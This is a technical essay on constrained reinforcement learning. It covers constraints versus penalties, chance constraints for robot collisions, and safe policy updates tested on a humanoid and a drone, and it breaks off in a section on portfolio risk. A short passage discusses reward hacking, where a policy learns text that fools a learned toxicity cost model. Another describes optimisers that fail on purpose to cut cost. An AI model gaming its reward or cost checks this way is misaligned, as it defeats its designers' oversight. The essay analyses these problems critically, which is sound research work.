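Constrained goals can violate independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a risky outcome has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, while a safe outcome has a reward of 0 and a safety score of +1. The average safety score must not be negative. A coin flip between the two outcomes is feasible and the risky outcome alone is not, so the coin flip is preferred. Mixing each option half and half with the safe outcome turns the coin flip into a lottery with an average reward of 0.25 and the risky outcome into one with an average reward of 0.5. Both lotteries are feasible, so the preference reverses.

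Their example for continuity mistakenly treats an outcome as infeasible when their payoffs make it feasible, but the same payoffs provide a valid example. The coin flip is better than the safe outcome, which is better than the risky one. Adding any chance of the risky outcome to the coin flip pushes the average safety score below zero, so the option drops from best to unacceptable without ever being exactly as good as the safe outcome.

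One could conclude that constrained goals are irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that the coin that decides between C and the other option has already been tossed, but the result is hidden. If the result is C, the agent's preference between A and B makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent should want whichever of the two it prefers. By this reasoning, a robot should not take a route on one trip in four if it would refuse that route as a fixed policy.

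But a limit often applies to a whole fleet or a whole year, and then the risk allowed on one trip can reasonably depend on the other trips. The defence of independence is therefore more convincing for a passenger on a single trip than for a fleet operator with an annual accident target. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the biological example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. They argue that no single reward can represent the animal's goal, because it has a requirement to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise.

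Another option is to give up continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that this leads to a ranked list of rewards, in which a lower reward matters only when the higher ones are tied. If safety came first on the list, a robot would never accept extra risk for any amount of the lower rewards, so it would stay parked wherever moving added some risk.

### A fixed price that fails

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses a two-state problem to show that no fixed weighting of reward and safety can replace a constraint. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both measures. The average safety score must be at least zero. The discount factor is zero to keep the sums simple, so only the first step counts.

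Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and stays with probability p when it is there. Its average reward is 1 − 0.8p and its average safety score is 0.8p − 0.6, so the constraint requires p ≥ 0.75.

| Probability of staying left | Average reward | Average safety score | Feasible? | Reward plus safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | No | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes | 0.4 |
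| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 |

The best feasible stationary policy stays left with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4, twice the 0.2 earned by the only feasible deterministic policy, which always stays. This ratio holds for any starting probability above 0.5 and below 1.

We can replace the constraint with a penalty λ on the safety score, so that moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying left is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves, which breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it always stays and gives up half the available reward. At λ = 1, the optimal multiplier, every policy has the same total of 0.4, as the last column shows, so maximising this total does not favour 0.75 over any other probability.

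This is compatible with a zero duality gap, because the gap compares values and not policies. The maximum of the Lagrangian at multiplier λ is 1 − 0.6λ when λ is at most 1, and 0.2 + 0.2λ above that. This maximum is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.4, the reward of the best feasible policy. Maximising the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier therefore gives the highest reward attainable under the constraint, but does not identify a policy that attains it. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but that other policies may maximise it too. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, such other policies must exist, because maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is an ordinary Markov decision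 process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected result. But if the opponent can respond, only the equally random strategy remains safe. Similarly, only the policy with p = 0.75 still earns 0.4 when the multiplier can change.

The loss is large here because there are only two deterministic policies. In a problem with thousands of states, a slightly higher penalty may change the action in only one of them, so the best deterministic policy obtainable with a fixed penalty may be close to the constrained optimum. The example shows that some problems have no fixed penalty that works, but not that fixed penalties usually work badly.

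### Letting the reward or the state change

Szepesvári's argument assumes that the reward is fixed and that the agent observes only the original state. Dropping either assumption allows algorithms designed for a single reward to solve constrained problems.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) lets the reward change during learning. It covers problems in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at those points. These problems include constrained Markov decision processes, imitating an expert, and exploring an environment as evenly as possible. Exploring evenly may require an agent to randomise, but any fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so not every such goal can be represented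 by a fixed reward.

Their method turns the problem into a game. Any well-behaved convex function can be written as

$$f(\nu)=\max_{\ell}\;\Big(\sum_{s,a}\ell(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)-f^*(\ell)\Big),$$

where ℓ assigns a charge to every pair of state and action, and f\* is a function that depends only on those charges. In each round, one player sets the charges and the other runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that avoids them. For even exploration, places that the agent has visited often become expensive. For a constraint, the charge on costly actions rises while the agent exceeds the limit, which gives the familiar primal-dual loop.

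The proof uses each player's average regret, which is how much worse the player did per round than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. If both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so does the gap between the value of the averaged occupancy measure and the best value. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds. As in the basic loop, the average converges, but the latest policy may not. In Szepesvári's example, a learner that finds only deterministic policies would have to stay left in three quarters of the rounds. The paper's title is accurate if the reward may change from round to round.

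Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the multipliers to the state. Their example can be pictured as a patrol robot with a base and two areas to watch. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each area and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the areas, and from an area it can stay or return to the base. In all three places, choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal, and the robot then spends a third of its time in each.

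No fixed weights lead the robot to this policy. Suppose it earns 1 for each step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in an area. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays forever in the area with that weight. If both are exactly 1, every policy is equally good.

Their solution uses an ordinary algorithm to learn, during training, what to do in every state for every combination of multipliers. The multipliers then continue to change during deployment. Each area's multiplier rises after a period in which the robot has spent too little time there, and falls after one in which it has spent more than required. The multiplier therefore tracks the accumulated shortfall, and the robot switches areas when the shortfall becomes large.

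Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour satisfies every requirement in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the multipliers and B bounds how far the reward at any step can be from its requirement. A smaller step brings the reward closer to the optimum but makes the multipliers change more slowly. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by some margin and that the learner's estimates are unbiased.

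In one test, an agent using the method had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. On the three-place problem, an ordinary primal-dual method had to relearn its policy whenever the multipliers changed. After a multiplier crossed the critical value, the policy took about 8,000 more training runs to switch, so the shortfall grew larger than with the first method.

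This guarantee suits a patrol, where the robot can make up for missed time, but not collision avoidance, because the robot cannot undo a collision. If the cost counted collisions, the multiplier would rise only after the robot had hit something. It would also fall during a long safe period, until the robot was maximising reward alone. The multiplier cannot go below zero, which limits how much credit a safe period can build up. The method still needs limits, because it adjusts the multipliers by comparing the robot's behaviour with a required share.

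### Is a limit easier to set than a price?

Much of the practical argument for constraints is that people can state a limit more easily than a penalty weight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right weight depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Designers usually have to find it by trial and error.

Suppose a robot earns 10 if it reaches its goal by a shortcut and 8 if it takes a detour. On the shortcut, 1% of trips end in a collision, and the robot then receives a penalty instead of the 10. The penalty has to exceed 190 to make the robot choose the detour, because at 190 the shortcut also earns 8 on average (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 190 = 8). If better brakes halve the chance of a collision, the penalty has to exceed 390, even though the shortcut is now safer. A limit of one collision in a thousand trips rules out the shortcut in both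 cases without adjustment.

But this example favours the limit only if the operator's obligation is to keep the collision rate below it. Suppose instead that each collision costs the operator 200 in repairs, on top of the lost reward. A penalty of 200 then makes the robot take the detour with the old brakes and the shortcut with the new ones, which is the right choice each time. The limit would forbid the shortcut even after the new brakes had made it worth taking. A penalty works well when the owner pays for the damage and knows how much it will cost. It is harder to justify when the harm falls on bystanders, who have not agreed to any trade-off between their injuries and the owner's deliveries.

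The choice of cost and limit therefore belongs partly to people other than the programmer, such as a regulator or a client. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the designer's goals from the agent's and note that the designer may observe more than the agent. Their theorem extends to this case if the reward depends on the designer's observations. A cost likewise requires somebody to measure the harm and pass the result to the learner.

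A designer who sets a limit can still check the trade-off it implies, because the multiplier is roughly the extra reward gained per unit of loosening. In the example with two delivery routes, the multiplier was 100 units of reward per collision. If that seems absurdly high or low, the limit should probably be reconsidered. The designer can also postpone choosing a limit. Szepesvári describes robotics research at DeepMind in which the neural networks received the limit as an input, so that one set of networks covered a range of limits. This also reduced the oscillations of the Lagrangian method.

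### When the cost is wrong

Neither a limit on the cost nor a penalty for it protects against harm that the cost function omits. If a robot's cost function counts only contacts with its front bumper, the robot can satisfy any limit while scraping people with its sides. Reward maximisation makes this more likely, because the learner gains from any shortcut that the cost function misses. A limit on the number of days an investor's portfolio spends more than 10% below its peak has a similar weakness, since a strategy with steady small gains and a rare ruinous loss may satisfy it.

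Constraints have one advantage over fixed penalties when the designer is unsure about the cost. If the recorded cost is at least as high as the true harm for every state and action, then keeping the expected recorded cost below d also keeps the expected true harm below d. The designer can therefore overestimate the harm and lose only reward. A fixed penalty does not provide this guarantee because it does not hold the total cost to any particular level. The advantage disappears if the recorded cost overstates some harms and misses others.

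Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) argue in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* that constraints reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. They reason that the training algorithm penalises or rules out any attempt to gain reward by breaking a constraint. But it can do so only for violations that the cost function detects. When the cost is itself a learned model, such as a score for toxic language, the policy may learn to produce harmful text that receives a low score, just as it may learn to produce worthless text that receives a high reward.

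### Inferring constraints from demonstrations and language

A designer can try to learn the cost from behaviour instead of writing it down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer experts' unstated constraints from demonstrations, including cases with random environments, few demonstrations or several agents. For example, if a gardener always steers a robot around a flower bed when crossing it would be faster, the flower bed is probably off limits.

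The same demonstrations usually fit several constraints. The gardener might be protecting the flowers, avoiding soft ground or keeping away from the fence behind them, and these rules can allow different routes in another garden. The learner also needs to know what the expert was trying to achieve, because a route that looks like a sacrifice under one reward may be the best route under another. If the expert was only keeping average harm below a limit, the learner cannot assume that every demonstrated action was harmless.

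Chua and colleagues use bad demonstrations as well as good ones, and apply the idea to agents that work with text. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next word or part of a word. Their algorithm alternates between two phases. The first updates a reward model and several cost models to fit the demonstrations. The second trains the policy to earn the learned reward, with a multiplier on each learned cost and a limit on how much the policy can change in one update. To prepare the agent for unfamiliar conditions, they vary the environment during training, for example by adding spelling mistakes or text designed to provoke toxic replies. They also aim to reduce the average cost in the worst cases.

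Negative demonstrations can show harms that a careful expert would never reveal, but they do not always show what was wrong. For example, suppose a chatbot tells the user that the capital of France is Berlin and then insults the user. This reply alone does not show whether the fault is the error, the insult or both. The learner needs other examples that separate the two, and it may never assign a cost to a harm that appears in none of the demonstrations.

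Chua and colleagues tested the framework in a text-based navigation game where the dangerous zones could change. Agents with learned constraints committed fewer violations after the zones changed, and a compressed version of BERT, a small language model, committed none when fine-tuned with the constraints. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. A game with clearly defined danger zones is a much easier test than open conversation, where people may disagree about what counts as a violation. The algorithm also takes the limit on each cost as an input, so even with learned costs, a person has to decide how much of each harm to allow.

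## Limiting the probability of collision in robot learning

A limit on collisions is often most naturally stated as a probability. For example, a warehouse operator may want the robot to hit nothing on at least 95 trips out of 100. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit on expected total cost suits this requirement poorly, because a policy can satisfy it while behaving unsafely in every episode, provided the violations are small enough. They add that in driving, even one collision with a pedestrian is unacceptable.

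Suppose that each trip has 500 steps and the robot must be in a safe state 95% of the time on average. A robot that spends 25 steps of every trip dangerously close to people meets this limit. So does a robot that is safe on 19 trips out of 20 and unsafe throughout the other one. A chance constraint distinguishes between them:

$$\Pr{}_\pi(s_t\in S\ \text{for every}\ t=0,\dots,T)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where S is the set of safe states and T + 1 is the number of steps. An episode fails if it contains a single unsafe step, and further unsafe steps make no difference. The robot that comes too close on every trip has a failure probability of 100%, while the other one has 5%.

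*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* points out that this constraint is stricter than a limit on each step separately, because the probability refers to the whole episode. A robot with an independent 1% chance of entering an unsafe state at each of 500 steps would meet a 5% limit at every step but still enter an unsafe state in about 99% of its episodes.

### Charging only the first failure

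Chance constraints are considered hard to handle. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, attribute this difficulty to the constraint's dependence on the whole trajectory, so that it is generally not convex and does not fit the usual linear programme over occupancy measures. For collisions, however, there is a simple workaround.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, define risk as the probability of entering an error state, which ends the episode. They charge a cost of 1 when an episode ends in an error state and nothing otherwise. The total cost of an episode is then either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of failure:

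$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]=1\cdot\Pr{}_\pi(\text{failure})+0\cdot\Pr{}_\pi(\text{no failure}).$$

If episodes continue after a failure, the designer can add a flag to the state that switches from 0 to 1 at the first failure and stays there. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes this construction. The constraint counts a failure only when the flag switches. The flag doubles the number of states but makes the problem an ordinary CMDP, so the results on linear programming and duality apply under their usual conditions.

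The equality holds only if the cost is undiscounted. Geibel and Wysotzki note that a discounted risk is never higher than the true one, and it can be far lower. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for 0.049, so a robot that collided at that step in every episode would satisfy a 5% limit on discounted risk.

If only the first collision counts, the robot has no reason to avoid another once the flag is set. Ending the episode at the first collision solves this during training, but in a warehouse someone still has to make sure that the robot stops after a collision.

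Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm learns the expected reward and the risk of each action separately, and chooses the action with the highest value of ξ × reward − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives approximately the safest policy and shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. They tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two edges, where 21% of moves went in the wrong direction, and allowed a risk of 13% from each starting state. The policy with the highest reward had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two cells, while the safest policy had a value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that met the limit everywhere.

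This limit applies to every starting state, so safe starts cannot make up for dangerous ones, as they can when the constraint averages over starting states. But the algorithm is a heuristic that considers only deterministic policies, and it is not guaranteed to converge when reward is discounted and risk is not. Geibel and Wysotzki also used it to control the outflow of a chemical feed tank whose level and concentrations had to stay within bounds with a chosen probability. It needed only samples, whereas an earlier solution to a simpler version of the problem had needed linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows.

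A flag is not enough if failure means exceeding a budget, such as a maximum amount of wear on a joint. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state. They round the initial budget down and each charge up, so that the rounded model never underestimates the probability of overspending. If the robot takes action a at step h with budget b left, that probability satisfies

$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q\big(s',\,b-\text{charge},\,h+1\big).$$

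A planner can work backwards from the last step, where q is 1 if the budget is used up and 0 otherwise. The number of states grows with the number of budget levels. Lu and Yi's theorem assumes access to a solver that can find the best policy, but they do not claim that finding it is fast.

### The price of counting unsafe steps

Many algorithms do without a flag and count the unsafe steps instead. By the union bound, the probability of failure is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number at or below δ satisfies the chance constraint. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* uses this limit as an average, requiring the expected share of unsafe steps to be at most δ/(T + 1).

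With 500 steps per episode and δ = 5%, the expected number of unsafe steps must stay below 0.05 per episode, or one step in 10,000. If a failing episode contains 20 unsafe steps on average, at most 0.05/20 = 0.25% of episodes may fail, which is 20 times stricter than the designer intended. If a failing robot stays in an unsafe state for the whole episode, the limit is 500 times stricter.

The extra strictness reduces the reward. In the earlier example of the robot with two routes, the short one earns 10 and ends in a collision 4% of the time, the long one earns 6 and is safe, and the limit is 1%. Under the chance constraint, the robot takes the short route on a quarter of its trips and earns 7 on average. If each collision leaves it pressed against the obstacle for 20 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps per trip is 0.8 times the share of short trips. Keeping that number below 0.01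 limits the share to 1.25%. The robot then earns 6.05 on average, losing nearly all the extra reward it could have earned within the risk the operator was willing to accept.

Chen and colleagues give a general bound on this loss. Let P\* be the best reward under the chance constraint and P̂ the best reward under the stricter limit on unsafe steps. Then

$$\hat P\;\le\;P^*\;\le\;\hat P+\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

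where λ̂ is the multiplier of the stricter problem, in units of reward per unit of average safe time. Any policy that meets the chance constraint is unsafe for at most a share δ of the time on average, so P\* cannot exceed the best reward under that looser limit. The looser limit differs from the strict one by δT/(T + 1). Because the best reward is a concave function of the limit, loosening it by that amount adds at most λ̂ times as much reward. For the two routes with 500-step trips, λ̂ is 2,500 and the upper bound is 31, although no policy earns more than 10. The bound becomes useful when the constraint is easy to satisfy and the multiplier is therefore small.

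Another option is to improve the probability of safety directly. For a policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\Pr(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\text{episode safe}\}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The learner follows this gradient by running episodes and making the actions in the safe ones more likely. Chen and colleagues introduced a version for constrained algorithms and later one with less variance. Mestres and colleagues derive the gradient as a special case of a formula for any bounded function of the trajectory. The signal is sparse because an episode with five near misses counts the same as one with none. If one episode in a thousand fails, a batch of a thousand contains about one example of what to avoid.

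### When failing is cheaper than succeeding

A limit on the probability of failure allows failures up to that limit, and an optimiser may select a policy that fails on purpose to reduce cost. Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one with a cost of 0 that always fails and one with a cost of 1 that succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest average cost chooses each action half the time. It succeeds 25% of the time at an average cost of 0.5, although always choosing the second action would succeed 50% of the time.

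Schmid and colleagues also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 60% while using as little energy as possible. The standard policy showed the same behaviour, sometimes giving up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise taking a long, safe route. Their method instead minimises the cost of safe trajectories only. Over 1,000 simulations, this lowered the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7. The method again uses a CMDP, with the cost so far added to the state.

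Whether failed trips should count depends on how much harm a failure does. Letting a building reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer is a reasonable trade of comfort for lower bills, and the violation is reversible. If a plane crashes, the fuel it saved doesn't matter to the airline. The incentive to fail also depends on how the designer writes the reward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, the agent earned a reward only at a goal, so it lost that reward by entering an error state. The incentive is strongest when the agent is penalized for every step and a failure ends the episode.

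### From limited damage to learned estimates of risk

A robot that learns in the real world can cause damage long before its policy is any good. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, dealt with a robot arm that had trained in simulation and had to adapt to its real body. They limited expected damage at every update, on the assumption that a weak movement does less harm than a strong one. If p is the proportion of unsafe steps and damage is at most proportional to the torque limit τ, the constraint becomes

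$$p\,\tau\le D,$$

where D is the allowed expected damage in suitable units. The arm starts with a torque limit so low that the constraint would hold even if every step were unsafe. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures p and adds two allowances: one for the effect of a higher torque limit, the other for the change in the policy. It then sets τ to D divided by the total.

Both allowances are pessimistic. The torque allowance assumes that every movement the old limit had cut short will become unsafe. The policy allowance treats all the probability that the update moves to other actions as unsafe, which adds about 13 percentage points to p with the settings that Held and colleagues used for adaptation. If half of all steps were unsafe and D were 0.5, the new torque limit would be at most about 0.8 newton metres, compared with a maximum of 3 in their simulations.

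The task was to swirl a cup without spilling. In simulation, leaving out either allowance led to violations of the damage limit. Some runs of the full method with small batches also violated it, but none with larger batches did. On a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, expected damage stayed below the limit in all three runs. With a cup full of almonds, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 in just over eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. However, the "damage" in the constraint was only a formula, since nobody had measured how harm varies with torque. The approach also needs a harmless low-power mode, which an arm has but a drone lacks because it falls without enough thrust.

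Later work estimates the danger of each action before the robot takes it. In *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kiemel (2024) simulates what would happen if an arm took the proposed action and then braked to a stop. If the simulation shows a collision, the arm brakes immediately. This strictly prevents collisions with fixed obstacles and with the arm itself, but a moving obstacle can still easily hit the stationary arm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) used braking in three simulated environments. The arm collided every 14 to 32 seconds on average, always with a moving obstacle.

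They therefore trained a backup policy to avoid collisions. Simulating its movements two seconds ahead took more than twice as long as the movements themselves, which is too slow for a real robot. So they generated a large set of random situations offline, let the backup policy take over in each, and recorded whether a collision followed. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome. While the robot learns its actual task, the backup policy replaces any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

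With random actions and no backup, collisions happened about every three seconds. After training on a reaching task near a moving person, the arm reached 0.79 targets per second and collided every 96 seconds on average. A stricter threshold doubled the time between collisions to 191 seconds but reduced the arm's speed to 0.49 targets per second. In an environment where someone kept throwing balls at the arm, it collided every 89 seconds on average even with the stricter threshold, because no position was permanently safe. If collisions occur at a steady rate, the risk of one in any ten-second episode is about 11%.

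The threshold applies to one action at a time and depends on the network's estimate, so it is not a chance constraint. A designer who wants a particular δ has to find the threshold by experiment. Kiemel and colleagues also ran a reaching policy on a real KUKA arm, assuming that the obstacles moved as they had in training.

### A gradient step that keeps the policy feasible

Mestres and colleagues build safety into the policy update instead. They start from robust safe gradient flow, an optimisation method that changes the ordinary gradient step as little as possible while keeping the constraint satisfied. Write the constraint as G(θ) ≤ 0, where G is the expected cost minus its limit. The method moves the parameters from θ to θ + hξ, where h is the step size and the direction ξ solves

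$$\min_\xi\ \tfrac12\|\xi-\nabla J_r(\theta)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha G(\theta)+\nabla G(\theta)^\top\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0 .$$

The positive constants α and β control how cautious the method is. If the policy is well within the limit, the ordinary step usually satisfies the condition, and the method leaves it unchanged. When the policy is close to the limit, the method shortens the step or changes its direction.

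Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the reward gradient is 1, the gradient of G is 0.5, and α = β = 1. Increasing the parameter then raises both reward and cost. At G = −0.1, the largest permitted direction is ξ = 0.17, so the step shrinks by 83%. At G = 0, the policy is at its limit and the parameter does not change. At G = 0.1, the policy breaks the constraint and the method sets ξ = −0.28, which lowers reward to move the policy back toward safety.

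A short calculation shows why a feasible policy remains feasible. If the gradient of G changes at a rate of at most L, then

$$G(\theta+h\xi)\le G(\theta)+h\nabla G(\theta)^\top\xi+\tfrac{Lh^2}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le(1-\alpha h)\,G(\theta)-\tfrac h2(\beta-Lh)\|\xi\|^2 .$$

The second inequality uses the condition on ξ. If h is below both 1/α and β/L, the last term cannot be positive and 1 − αh lies between 0 and 1. G therefore stays at or below zero if it starts there, and a positive G falls to at most 1 − αh times its previous value.

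A learner has only estimates of G and the gradients. Mestres and colleagues prove that, over K updates with a constant step size, the following holds with probability at least 1 − Kη:

$$G(\theta_t)\le(1-\alpha h)^tG(\theta_0)+\big(1-(1-\alpha h)^t\big)\,\bar c,\qquad \bar c=\zeta+\varepsilon+\frac{(\sqrt n\,\zeta'+\varepsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta-Lh)} .$$

Here η is the allowed probability of error at each update, n is the number of policy parameters, ε is the sampling error, and ζ and ζ′ bound the bias in the estimates of G and of each component of its gradient. A learner that starts with a safe policy never exceeds the limit by more than c̄. If the learner starts with an unsafe policy, the initial violation decays towards c̄. The designer can avoid any violation by tightening the limit by c̄ in advance.

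The theorem assumes that the estimates are bounded, G is smooth, and the problem for ξ has a solution at every update. The number of episodes it requires per update grows roughly in proportion to n/ε². A separate result shows that, under further conditions, some of the policies come close to a point where no small permitted change would improve the reward, though this point may be only a local optimum.

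### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a palm-sized Crazyflie drone. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, in ten-second episodes, then ran them on the robots without further learning.

| Task | Safe states | Intended δ | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure between the feet | 10% | 520 million |
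| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 590 million |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 5% | 790 million |

The reward step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. On all three humanoid tasks, the new method broke the safety limits much less often than plain PPO trained on the same reward. In walking, it eventually earned a similar reward. This comparison is weak because plain PPO had no information about most of the limits.

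In the squatting task, which is a better test, the new method was safer and performed better than constrained policy optimisation (CPO). It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, and performed about as well. But PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states matched the new method in both safety and performance when the penalty had the right weight. Mestres and colleagues object that the right weight varies greatly between tasks and that nobody knows it in advance. Their results therefore support the new method more as a way to avoid tuning than as a way to get better policies.

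The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while some obstacles moved at random and others came straight at it. Here, plain PPO did receive penalties for entering the safety margin or being about to enter it. It still sacrificed safety for a higher return, and larger penalties destabilized its training. The new method kept violations low throughout training with a comparable return. Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have helped PPO. On the real drone, the policy avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the researchers give no failure rate from repeated flights.

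Mestres and colleagues trained these policies on a cumulative cost based on the union bound, because training on the chance constraint itself tended to stall learning. They think the sparse signal may be the reason. An unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to the total, and a safe step subtracts up to δ/(T + 1), with less subtracted as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero guarantees a failure probability of at most δ.

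But they discounted the cost, because this worked better in practice. They prove that the guarantee then weakens from δ to δκ, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵏ over the steps of the episode. For the humanoid, with 500 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so a δ of 10% only bounds the probability of failure at 300%. For the drone, with 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300. At these settings, the theorem guarantees nothing about the probability of failure, even for a policy that satisfies the cumulative constraint exactly. Tightening the limit by a factor of κ would restore the guarantee but make the robot far more cautious.

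The experiments also fall far short of the conditions for the bound on violations during training. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each component of the gradient estimate can be as large as 1, a sampling error of 0.01 with η = 1/20,000 requires about 76 billion episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations, each contributing 24 steps, or about half a second of movement. The cost estimates stop at the end of that half second, which adds bias. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they met neither the required number of episodes nor the condition on the step size, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias of their estimates. For crawling, they also lowered the height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, but the theorem covers only updates under a fixed limit.

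The intended limits would be lenient in daily use. A 5% chance of failure in every ten seconds of flight means an average of 18 failed episodes an hour, although a failure here is an approach to within 10 cm, not necessarily a collision. The tests also did not show that a real robot can learn safely from the start. The squatting practice alone amounts to 137 days of continuous movement, all of it in simulation, where falls do no damage.

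## Limiting large losses in portfolio selection

A limit on the probability of failure suits collisions better than financial losses, which vary in size. An investor can withstand many small losses but may never recover from a large one. After a 40% loss, wealth has to grow by 67% to return to its earlier level.

### Investing as a sequence of decisions

In *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, the state consists of the market's history, the investor's wealth and the share of wealth currently in each asset. The action is a new set of shares, called portfolio weights. Suppose that asset i has weight bᵢ before trading and aᵢ afterwards, and that Gᵢ is the ratio of its next price to its present one. With a cost of κ per unit traded, and any remaining wealth in cash that earns nothing, wealth changes according to

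$$W_{t+1}=W_t\Big[1+\sum_i a_i\,(G_i-1)-\kappa\sum_i|a_i-b_i|\Big].$$

Price changes shift the portfolio weights even if the investor does nothing, so the state has to include the weights. If the reward at each step is log(W_{t+1}/W_t), the rewards add up to log(W_T/W₀), the log growth of wealth over the whole period.

A small investor's trades hardly affect prices, so researchers can test any number of policies on the same record of past prices. Large orders move prices, and *FR-LUX* (Zhang, 2025) adds a cost for this that grows with the square of the trade's size.

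Trading costs can determine whether a policy makes money. At 0.1% per trade, a policy that replaces its whole portfolio every day pays 0.1% to sell and 0.1% to buy, or 0.2% of its wealth daily. Over 252 trading days, this uses up about 40% of the starting wealth. Zhang also shows that, with proportional costs, the best immediate decision is not to trade when an asset's weight is within a band around its ideal value.

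### From safety first to conditional value at risk

An asset with a higher average return can carry a greater risk of large losses. In each period, asset A gains 8% with probability 0.95 and loses 40% otherwise. Asset B gains 6% when A gains and loses 10% when A loses. A has the higher average return, but over 20 periods it has a 64% chance of losing 40% at least once.

A. D. Roy proposed a rule for such choices in 1952, in an article called "Safety First and the Holding of Assets". The investor names a disastrous return f and tries to make the probability of doing that badly as small as possible. Roy supposed that the investor knows only the mean m and the standard deviation σ of each portfolio's return. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

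$$\Pr(R\le f)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{(m-f)^2},$$

so the investor picks the portfolio with the highest value of (m − f)/σ. If disaster means a loss of 5% or more, the bound is 97% for A and 12% for B, and Roy's rule selects B. The true probability is 5% for both. The rule makes a sensible choice here only because the standard deviation reflects the size of A's loss. An investor who knew the exact probabilities and looked at nothing else would be indifferent between losing 10% and losing 40%.

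The 95% value at risk also ignores how large the losses are in the worst 5% of cases. For a loss Z, it is the smallest number z for which Pr(Z ≤ z) is at least 0.95. Because A gains 8% exactly 95% of the time, its value at risk is −8%, which represents a gain. B's is −6%, so A is the safer asset by this measure.

| Measure | Asset A | Asset B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5.6% | 5.2% |
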